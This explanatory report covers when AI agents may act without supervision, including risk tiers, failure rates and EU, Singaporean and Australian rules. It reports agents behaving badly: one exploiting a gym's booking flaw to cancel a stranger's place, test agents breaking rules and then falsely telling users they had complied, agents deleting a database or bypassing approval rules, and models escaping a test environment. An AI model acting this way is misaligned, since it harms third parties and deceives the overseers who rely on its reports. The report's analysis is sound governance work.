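# When an AI agent may act without human supervision: acceptable failure rates, audits, liability and disclosure

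## What is being decided when an agent is left to act alone

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. A chatbot can draft a refund letter for a person to send, while an agent can send the letter and pay the refund. Agents now run code, answer customers, change accounts and use other people's websites, often with nobody approving the individual steps. An action is unsupervised if it takes effect before a person has approved it, and organisations that use agents have to decide which unsupervised actions to allow. The decision depends on how often the agent gets that kind of action wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone would notice, who would pay for the harm, and who has a right to know.

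### How an agent works

Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools and instructions. People can assemble an agent from these parts themselves, as PBS explained in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. The agent works in a loop. The model reads the request, chooses an action and writes it as a call to a tool. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another call, or when something stops it.

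A fictional retailer's customer-service agent handles 10,000 refund requests a week. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, reads the price and delivery date, opens the returns policy, and calls the payment tool. Only the last step moves money. The same agent can also change account details and delete records. A mistaken refund costs the retailer $80 on average, a wrongly changed account $4,000, and a deleted customer database $4 million. All figures are invented.

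An agent can make many tool calls on a single job. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated office jobs and counted a median of 22 tool calls per run, or 41 when the software told the agent to keep going until the job was done. A person approving every call in the second case would have had to make a median of 41 decisions per job.

### The parties and the degrees of supervision

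The developer makes the model or the agent. (EU law has a related term, the provider, for the party that puts an AI system on the market.) The deployer, here the retailer, puts the agent to work under its own authority. The user, here the customer with the broken kettle, gives the agent its task, and the customer's interests differ somewhat from the retailer's. A third party is anyone else the agent affects, such as another customer whose address it overwrites by mistake. Several companies can share a role. Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud company that hosts the model to those that may bear some responsibility.

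These parties choose how closely anyone supervises the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. It separates this from capability, since a very capable agent may have to consult someone before each step and a weak one may run unattended on a narrow job. It sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. For deciding whether an action may go ahead, the timing of human involvement matters most, and four degrees are enough to describe it.

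| Degree of supervision | What happens to a refund | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent prepares the refund and waits at an approval step | Refuse it |
| A person watching who can interrupt | The refund goes out while an employee follows the agent's activity | Stop the next one, occasionally this one |
| Review afterwards | The refund goes out and an employee checks the records later | Reclaim the money, correct the agent |
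| None | The refund goes out and nobody looks | Respond if someone complains |

A person decides before the money moves only when approval is required. In the other three rows, the refund is an unsupervised action, even if an attentive employee is watching the screen. Watching works fairly well against a run of bad refunds but hardly at all against a deletion that takes one second. A deployer can also use an automated check, which is software, often another AI model, that allows or blocks an action in place of a person. An action that passes this check is still unsupervised.

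A deployer need not pick one row for everything the agent does, though many seem to. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), practitioners often end up choosing between letting an agent run alone and report at the end, and requiring someone to approve every step.

### The gym booking

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. The assistant used OpenClaw, which Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes as a free agent that runs on the owner's computer with a model of the owner's choice. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes what followed. The agent found a way around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not check whether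 the person cancelling a place was the person who held it, and the agent discovered this by cancelling the place of the customer at the head of the queue. It told Andrew that the cancellation "actually went through", and he had moved from fourth place to third. He asked the agent to put the other customer back, but it could not.

The story rests on Andrew's own account, and many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products. But the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security agency, took the report seriously enough to issue advice the next day. ASD (2026) classed the episode as a risk of "specification gaming", where an agent satisfies the wording of an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person approve and monitor actions, particularly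 where other people's services are involved. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers would usually refuse to behave this way. Even if some details of Andrew's account turn out to be wrong, the mechanism it describes is ordinary, since an agent pursuing a goal met a barrier and used a flaw to get past it.

Anyone grading this agent on task completion would give it full marks. Andrew wanted classes and got them; he wanted to move up and he did. The stranger's lost place appears nowhere in that score. Nor did the stranger, the gym or the software company have any part in deciding how closely to supervise the agent, since Andrew was both its user and its deployer. (Who would have had to compensate them, had the loss been larger, is a question for liability law.)

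### Failing, breaking a rule and doing harm

An agent fails a task when it does not reach the requested result. It breaks a rule when it does something that the law, its deployer or the owner of a system forbids. Harm is a loss to somebody. Each can happen without the others. If the retailer's agent cannot find an order and hands the request to an employee, it has failed, but there are few other consequences. If it pays a genuine claim without checking the customer's identity as required, it has completed the task but broken a rule, and nobody loses money until skipping the check leads it to pay a fraudster. It can also follow every rule and still lose the retailer $80 by accepting a convincing fake photograph of a kettle.

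Two measurements are necessary. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the requested result. The failure rate is the share of actions that go wrong in a way defined beforehand, including completing a task by forbidden means. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because one counts tasks and the other counts actions, and because a task can succeed and still involve a violation.

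A large share of an agent's successful runs can involve a breach of procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined a standard test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of the runs counted as successes involved some breach. In the shop, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 79% to 58% once breaches disqualified a run. Mistral-Large-3 had beaten Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61%, but lost by 16% to 27% on the stricter count. A retailer choosing between those two on the original success rates would therefore have picked the model that completed fewer runs without a breach. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The stricter count disqualifies an agent for misstating a policy or ignoring a customer's question, as well as for taking a forbidden action. On actions and policy alone,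 GPT-5 complied in 91% of the shop runs.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues provides fairly strong evidence that missing a rule is not the main reason agents break it. They built 97 scenarios in seven fictional organisations. In each scenario, a user hands over a job and leaves, and the agent cannot finish the job without breaking a rule, for instance by releasing a payment that still lacks a signature. The agent should do what the rule allows, then stop and report. Twelve open models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, broke rules written in an internal document in 32.2% of runs on average, and in 43.6% when instructed to persist until the work was done. In 98.3% of the violations under the instruction to persist, the agent had retrieved text containing the rule before it first used a work tool. When the user stated the same rule in the task itself, violations fell to 4.7%,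 or 8.5% with the instruction to persist.

The experiment forced a conflict in every scenario and included no proprietary models, so these figures do not estimate how often agents misbehave in an ordinary week. The differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves. Under persistence the models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% on document rules, so the choice of model matters a great deal. For the retailer, a refund limit in the policy manual may restrain the agent much less than the same limit in its instructions. Violations can also be hard to catch in later review. In a sample of violations that another AI model classified, two of the twelve models told the user in most cases that they had complied, and an employee who read only the agent's closing report would have approved those cases.

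Even an accurate count of failures does not show how much each one costs. Suppose two agents each handle the retailer's 10,000 requests and each gets 100 wrong, a success rate of 99%. The first agent's errors are all mistaken refunds, and they cost $8,000 in total. The second agent makes 99 mistaken refunds and deletes the customer database once, and its errors cost $4,007,920 in total.

### The case for leaving it alone, and the case against

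Supervision takes time. If an employee needs two minutes to check each refund, checking 10,000 refunds a week takes 333 hours, the work of more than eight full-time people, and customers wait for a decision the agent reached in seconds. Such an approval step could cost more than the errors it prevents. On long tasks, constant approval also defeats the purpose of delegating them. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) discusses the gym case alongside a mathematical result that Anthropic announced the same week, in which its model Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old problem after 650 failed ideas. The person overseeing the work said he had mostly contributed encouragement. Claude's persistence through those failures resembles the persistence that got Andrew's agent around the booking limits, and a deployer cannot easily get one without the other.

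Most practical experience with agents comes from programming, however. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. An agent's good record in programming is weak evidence that it will handle refunds well.

The case against letting an agent act alone begins with scale. An agent that misreads the returns policy repeats the mistake on every request it handles, while an employee's misreading is limited to one desk, where a colleague may overhear it. An agent's error can also be complete before anyone learns of it. Wang and colleagues, who analysed 695 publicly reported incidents, describe how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's working database in July 2025, during a period when he had forbidden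 changes. He found out afterwards. In another case, Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

Letting an agent act alone also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. An employee who approves a refund is responsible for it and can explain why they paid it. If an agent wrongly pays a refund on its own, the retailer has to work out afterwards whether the fault lay with whoever wrote the instructions, chose the model or granted the access, and each can blame the others.

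Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the strongest conclusion from such worries. They reviewed agent products and research against a list of values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, and argued that risks to people grow as users give up control. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy to offset those risks. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. They favour semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. They argue from cases and principles and do not measure how fast risk rises. They also use "fully autonomous" narrowly, to mean a system that writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance. A coding agent with unrestricted access to a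 company's servers could meet that definition, but the retailer's agent does not, even if nobody ever watches it, because it picks from a fixed list of tools.

The usual reply is that human supervision also fails. Wang and colleagues cite older research on automation showing that people who check a machine's recommendations come to accept them without real scrutiny, and that they are less ready to take over the better the machine performs. In their own collection, all twelve types of failure occurred both where users took part in each step and where the agent led. These findings don't prove that approval is useless, because nobody reports the uneventful runs and public incident reports therefore can't show which arrangement fails more often. But they do mean that a deployer has to show that its approvers catch errors. The missile example supports this, because the people who caught the false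 alarm had a second source of evidence, which a refund clerk who sees only the agent's summary lacks.

Both sides of this dispute tend to confuse how closely people watch an agent with what it is able to do. Feng and colleagues separate the two with the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may work all day without supervision and still have very little power to act. The retailer can likewise limit what its agent can do by limiting its tools. The agent can delete the customer database only because someone gave it a tool for doing so, which it does not need to issue refunds.

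## Sorting an agent's actions into risk tiers

A mistake by the retailer's agent can cost $80 or $4 million, depending on which tool it is using. A single rule for every action would either hold up thousands of small refunds or let a deletion through unchecked. Deployers therefore sort an agent's actions into risk tiers, which group actions that could do similar harm under the same rules. They have to do this before setting acceptable failure rates, since a rate that is tolerable for refunds may be far too high for deletions.

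### Listing what the agent can do

The deployer starts by listing every action that the agent's tools and credentials (the passwords, keys and access rights the tools use) make possible. The project plan is a poor guide because it covers only intended actions. For example, if the login behind the retailer's order-lookup tool can also overwrite orders, the list should include overwriting orders, even if the retailer thinks of the tool as read-only.

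The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, illustrates this with an invented case. A company gives an agent write access across its file system so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs, an action that a list based on the agent's job would have missed.

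For some agents, nobody can write a complete list of possible actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, notes that an agent with control of a computer and browser can take any action a person could take with them. The deployer can still list the accounts and systems such an agent can reach, and put any unforeseen action in the highest tier. Inspecting the code that runs the agent also helps, because it could reveal tools that nobody remembers granting. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposed scoring autonomy from this code, without observing the agent at work.

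### Grading each action

Each action then needs a severity grade, based on the harm a mistake could do. The average loss can be misleading because a single mistake can be much larger. For example, if the payment tool accepts any amount, an agent that drops the decimal point from an $80.00 refund pays out $8,000.

Reversibility depends on whether someone can undo the action and would notice the need to in time. IMDA's framework contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled, with one that sends emails to outsiders. It adds that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers an obligation such as a contract or sale.

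The number of people affected also matters, as does whether they agreed to the risk. A customer whose address the retailer's agent overwrites neither chose to use the agent nor benefits from the retailer's savings. The Singaporean and Australian guidance both omit consent from their grading factors. This is a gap because a deployer that grades only its own losses will underrate actions like the gym agent's cancellation of a stranger's place.

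Finally, the deployer should ask how fast errors can multiply. Refund errors accumulate over a week, while a bulk deletion does all its damage in one call. An error can also affect later steps. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent makes up an inventory figure, which leads to orders that are far too large or too small.

Both sets of guidance also factor in how likely an error is. Singapore's factors include complex tasks and contact with untrusted websites. But there is a good case for keeping likelihood out of the tier. Before testing, the deployer's estimate is mostly a guess, and an optimistic guess would move a dangerous action into a tier with lighter rules. If the tier reflects only possible harm, the deployer can measure the failure rate separately and compare it with the rate that tier allows.

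The grades still have to be combined into a tier, and averaging them can hide a serious risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores a whole agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and the scale of potential harm. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 would average only 1.17, so the framework puts an agent in the top tier if it scores 3 on any dimension. But a "public-facing" agent scores 3 for the scale of potential harm, so the rule, read literally, puts a bot that only answers customers' questions in the top tier. A milder rule works better for single actions. It keeps an action in a high tier if the harm would be severe or irreversible, however well the action scores elsewhere.

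Graded this way, the retailer's list comes out as follows, before the retailer has restricted any of the tools.

| Action | Harm from one mistake | Can someone undo it? | Who bears the harm | How errors multiply | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Usually small | Usually, with a correction | The customer who asked | The same wrong answer to many people | 1 |
| Refunds of any amount | $80 on average, with no upper limit | Sometimes, if the recipient cooperates | The retailer, which accepted the risk | Thousands a week | 3 |
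| Account changes | $4,000 | The record yes, the consequences often not | A customer who may not have asked for the change | One account at a time, but quickly | 3 |
| Bulk deletion | $4 million | Only from a separate backup | Every customer, and the retailer | All at once | 4 |

No actions are in tier 2 yet. As a starting rule, the agent could take tier 1 actions alone, and an employee would check a sample of them later. It could take tier 2 actions alone after passing a test. Tier 3 actions would need approval first, and only people would take tier 4 actions.

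### Classifying the action, the use or the whole agent

The retailer's table gives each action its own tier, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises its customers to do. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets an agent take low-risk, reversible actions by itself. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the operator receives a notice. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. Software at the gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, regardless of what the model writes. The same agent can therefore issue refunds without waiting for approval but need approval for deletions.

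The weakness of this approach is that an action's importance depends on its purpose. Changing a status from "open" to "closed" is trivial in a to-do list but serious in a claim for disability benefits. The EU's AI Act deals with this by classifying uses, and puts stricter duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring. This protects the people affected even when each step looks clerical. But Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, objects that the approach fits general-purpose AI poorly, because one system can work in many contexts with different risks. Actions within a single use can also differ greatly in risk. A hiring agent that sends interview reminders can do much less damage than one that rejects applicants.

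Interface prefers to classify the whole agent by its autonomy. Its five levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. Interface's brief is mainly about liability and borrows from British law on self-driving vehicles, which moves responsibility away from the occupant when the vehicle drives itself. Feng and colleagues base their five levels on the user's role, and suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. A single level is convenient for an insurer, or for another company whose systems the agent contacts, since neither can inspect all of the agent's tools.

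For a deployer, though, classifying by autonomy is close to circular, because the level largely describes how much supervision the agent gets, which is what the deployer is trying to decide. The level is also a poor guide to harm, as the agent with only a calculator shows. The numbers can mislead too, because different scales define them differently. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium that sets several scales side by side, includes one on which level 3 means equal collaboration between person and AI. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a level 3 agent takes the initiative over long periods and consults the user.

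*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording an agent's permission to take part in an action separately from its autonomy level, or how independently it may act. At one level the agent can only prepare a proposal, which may itself have a value limit. At a higher level it can act alone within fixed bounds, and at the highest it can also delegate to other agents. For instance, the retailer could let its agent propose any kind of account change but carry out only refunds.

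It is therefore best to decide separately for each action whether an agent may take it unsupervised. The action's severity grade should reflect what the agent is being used for, and someone should still review all the permissions together, because they can be more dangerous in combination than individually.

### What Singapore and Australia advise

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. In its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry (MDDI) described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

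Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's power before deploying it. The agent should get only the tools and data its task requires, and should follow a written procedure where one exists. Risky work, such as running code, should take place in a closed environment with limited access to networks and data. The framework favours limits built into software over limits written in the agent's instructions. The experiment by Lee and colleagues supports that preference, since agents sometimes broke even rules that the user had stated in the task. An agent cannot, however, call a tool that its software will not run.

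IMDA's framework suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for behaviour that is unusual for the agent. Users may add limits, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default. The framework is less clear about payments. It lists them among the irreversible actions, which would send every refund to an employee, but elsewhere it describes an arrangement where only payments above a set amount need approval. The second reading is more useful to the retailer because of the cost of approving every refund.

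The updated version includes a worked example from Dayos, a business-software company that uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of an error, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell in the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

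The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious. Their guidance, released on 1 May by the US cyber-security agency (CISA, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive process could be reduced or dropped, which may be safer than automating it. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. The guidance requires a person's approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, it allows agreement among several agents instead.

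The Australian advice seems inconsistent, because an organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would have few high-impact actions to approve. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice in response to a test in which OpenAI's models, with some safeguards deliberately off, got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agency advised starting with lower-risk uses and extending an agent's autonomy only as confidence and safeguards mature. The low-risk rule therefore looks like a starting point, at least for organisations that can show their controls work.

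Neither framework gives a numerical failure rate. IMDA tells organisations to judge whether the remaining risk is "tolerable", and Dayos's percentages are shares of requests, not error rates. A deployer can follow both frameworks and still not know whether one wrong refund in a hundred is acceptable. The Australian guidance asks for continuous evaluation but sets no pass mark. Singapore's advice may become more specific. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reported the launch of a testing kit in October, and the same month *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (CNA, 2026) reported that the government was strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous agents.

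### How tiering goes wrong

Steps that are harmless one at a time can do harm together. Suppose a fraudster persuades the retailer's agent to change the email address on someone's account, send a password-reset link to the new address, and then refund an old order to a new card. Each step is routine, but together they amount to account theft. Capping single refunds leaves a similar gap, because an agent with a $100 cap can still pay one customer five refunds of $90. The retailer also needs limits on totals and a rule that certain sequences go to a person, even if no single step would.

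In another of IMDA's case studies, an engineer using Tencent's coding agent may give standing approval to a command that fetches documentation. If a later command starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file, the system can ask for fresh approval.

An action can also be reversible for the deployer but irreversible for someone else. If an agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can lock the account again but cannot undo the exposure of whatever the intruder read. The requester's confirmation of the agent's proposal offers no protection, because an impostor would confirm it too. Dayos nevertheless treats password resets as fully reversible and concludes that errors cause no lasting damage. A better test of reversibility is whether the person affected would end up where they started. The retailer can correct an address in seconds, but that does not bring back a parcel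 that has already gone to the wrong house.

Even a careful list of risk tiers can be undermined if agents have more access than their tasks need. In another of the Australian guidance's scenarios, a company's support agent looks up account information, and the company connects an outside scheduling tool without properly reviewing its access. An attacker takes over the tool. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The access involved was too risky for a low tier, even if looking up an account belonged there. The guidance recommends checking permission at every request.

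A related danger is that a customer may use the agent to do things the customer could not do alone. If the retailer's agent can edit every account, a customer might persuade it to edit someone else's. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The retailer should therefore limit the agent's access during a conversation to the logged-in customer's account.

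Teams also face pressure to choose low-risk labels. The drug company MSD, also in IMDA's framework, gives agents with little autonomy a "lightweight" review and those with more autonomy a longer one. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it gives a team with a deadline a reason to describe its agent as simpler than it is. IMDA's account doesn't suggest that anyone at MSD has done so. The team that wants to launch an agent should not make the final decision on its tiers. Someone else can assign them, record the reasons, and re-examine a sample of the tier 1 labels.

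Rating actions as riskier than they are is also a mistake. AWS warns that applying the same oversight to every action creates bottlenecks for routine work. A queue full of trivial requests also leaves reviewers less time for the few that matter.

### Moving an action to a lower tier

A deployer can often lower an action's tier by changing the tool, without improving the agent. Refunds were in tier 3 because the payment tool accepted any amount. If the retailer caps unsupervised refunds at $100 and sends larger ones to an approval step, a dropped decimal point can no longer cost $8,000. If the tool also refunds only the card used for the order, a fraudster can't redirect the money. Capped refunds then fit in tier 2.

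The single-payment cap does little to limit how quickly losses add up. A malfunctioning agent that paid one $100 refund every second would lose $360,000 in an hour. Even if all 10,000 weekly requests led to $80 refunds, the normal total would average about $4,800 an hour, so the retailer could set an hourly limit of $10,000 and adjust it for busy periods. Once the total reached the limit, refunds would stop until an employee had checked them.

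Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in IMDA's framework, uses a similar ceiling for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum transfer equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it.

The risk from account changes is harder to reduce. Restricting the agent to the logged-in customer's account protects other customers, and delaying the change by a day and notifying the old email address gives the real owner a chance to object. But someone who has stolen the customer's password can log in too, and may also control the email account. With $4,000 at stake each time, the retailer should leave account changes in tier 3 for now.

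The retailer can take away the bulk deletion tool and let the agent flag individual records for an employee to delete. That removes the tier 4 action from the list, provided that the agent has no other credential that gives it access to the same database. The retailer should confirm this by trying to delete a test copy of the database with every credential the agent still has.

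## Where the law requires a human and where it lets an agent act alone

The retailer can set most of these tiers as it likes, because few laws require a person to approve what an agent does. The EU's AI Act bases that requirement on the system's purpose, while data protection law bases it on whether a machine alone made an important decision about somebody. A few narrower laws cover particular acts, such as refusing to pay for medical treatment or driving a car.

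### How the EU's AI Act reaches agents

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and most have almost none. The act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover them. The definition refers to "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers both agents that wait for approval and agents that never do. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the act's advisory forum was still discussing agents as a possible topic for its work in November 2026.

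An agent's legal duties therefore depend on how it is used. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) trace these duties to the field the agent works in, the external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. The same agent can be nearly unregulated in one job and high-risk in another. They classify common agents roughly as follows:

| The agent's job | High-risk under the AI Act? |
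|---|---|
| Answering customers and issuing refunds | No, unless it forms part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Processing invoices and payments | No, unless it evaluates people's creditworthiness |
| Writing and releasing code | Not for that reason alone, though EU cyber-security law may apply to the product |

A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device, or be such a product itself, where the product already needs an outside safety assessment. Or its intended purpose may appear in the act's Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, and it names only particular uses within each area. The retailer's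 refund agent is not on it. If the retailer also had the agent judge whether a customer was creditworthy enough to buy a kettle in instalments, that would be on it. (Detecting financial fraud is an express exception to the creditworthiness entry, so checking refund claims for fraud does not count as a credit assessment.)

An agent's risk class depends on the purpose its provider describes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. A deployer can also become a provider. If the retailer bought an ordinary customer-service agent and used it to assess credit, it would have changed the agent's intended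 purpose and would take on the provider's heavier duties.

### Human oversight does not change the class

The European Commission reasons in its draft guidelines that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so having a person sign off the system's output does not affect whether it falls under Annex III. The act makes human oversight one of the duties that follow once a system is high-risk.

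There is an exemption, in Article 6(3) of the act, for systems on the list that do not materially influence a decision. The provider assesses for itself whether the system meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished
- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
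- it prepares for an assessment that comes later

The degree of human involvement can help show that a system fits one of these descriptions, but adding an approval step does not create an exemption. Under the draft, software that sorts school applications by the year group applied for performs a procedural task, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the label is already a judgement. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case is too close to the decision to count as preparation, whoever makes the final decision. A listed system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or finances, can never use the exemption.

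The draft also covers agents that divide up a job. Suppose the retailer splits its instalment check among three agents. One collects the customer's bank statements, another scores them and a third writes the refusal. The first might qualify for the exemption on its own, but the Commission would assess the three together as one high-risk system because their linked actions serve one listed purpose. Functions that are separable and do not feed into the decision can still be exempt.

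The draft's wording is not entirely clear, though. One paragraph applies the combined assessment to agentic systems only where their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph can be read as denying the exemption to every component of an agentic system, even one that does not affect a decision. The first, narrower version fits the rest of the draft better, but the final text should make clear which applies.

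The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, as the law firm Osborne Clarke noted in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The firm warned that the exemption could turn out narrower than many providers expect. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance-software company Secure Privacy, reported that the Commission meant to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have done so by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but regulators are likely to start from it.

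### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar means.

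None of that amounts to approving each action. The best evidence that the omission is deliberate is the article's last paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. This paragraph would add much less if the general rule already required someone to approve every action. One of the act's recitals (explanatory passages), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports the same reading. It describes overseers deciding "if, when and how to intervene", which implies that they will sometimes leave the system alone.

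A high-risk agent may therefore take unsupervised actions, but a stop button is not always enough. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context, and must aim to prevent or minimise harm. If an agent that manages an electricity network could disconnect a hospital faster than anyone could press stop, the provider would have to add an approval step for that action, remove the agent's ability to take it, or show that some other safeguard works. For slower or reversible actions, it could be enough for a person to watch the agent and interrupt it when needed. No court has yet decided which actions need more than a stop button, because Article 14 does not apply yet.

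According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep logs and notify the people affected. If they have reason to think that even correct use may present a serious risk, they must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers can organise their own staff, but they must carry out the oversight measures that the provider indicates, so a provider that specifies approval for certain actions can in effect make approval compulsory for its customers.

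Article 26 does reserve one kind of decision for humans: police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a system that identifies people remotely from recordings after the event. A face match from old security footage can be a lead, but not the only basis for such a decision.

### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the product duties to 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

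A provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

Until December 2027, a company can deploy an agent that ranks job applicants in the EU without complying with Article 14 or 26. Even after that, the act generally won't apply to systems already in use before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest. But the act's bans on certain practices already apply, as do other laws. Nannini and colleagues list data protection law among those that apply to an agent handling customers'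 queries and orders.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the closest European law comes to a general right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment with no human involvement.

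A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the contract condition so that a company could rely on it even if a human could have made the decision.

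In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice decided the SCHUFA case, which mainly concerned whether a decision was "solely" automated. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not enforce her rights against either the lender or the agency, since the lender could say it had not calculated the score and the agency could say it had not refused the loan.

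Under the ruling, a court might well find that the agent made the decision if the employee who approves its recommendations accepts nearly all of them. The ruling does not define how much reliance is too much, so a deployer should record how often its approvers disagree with the agent, and why.

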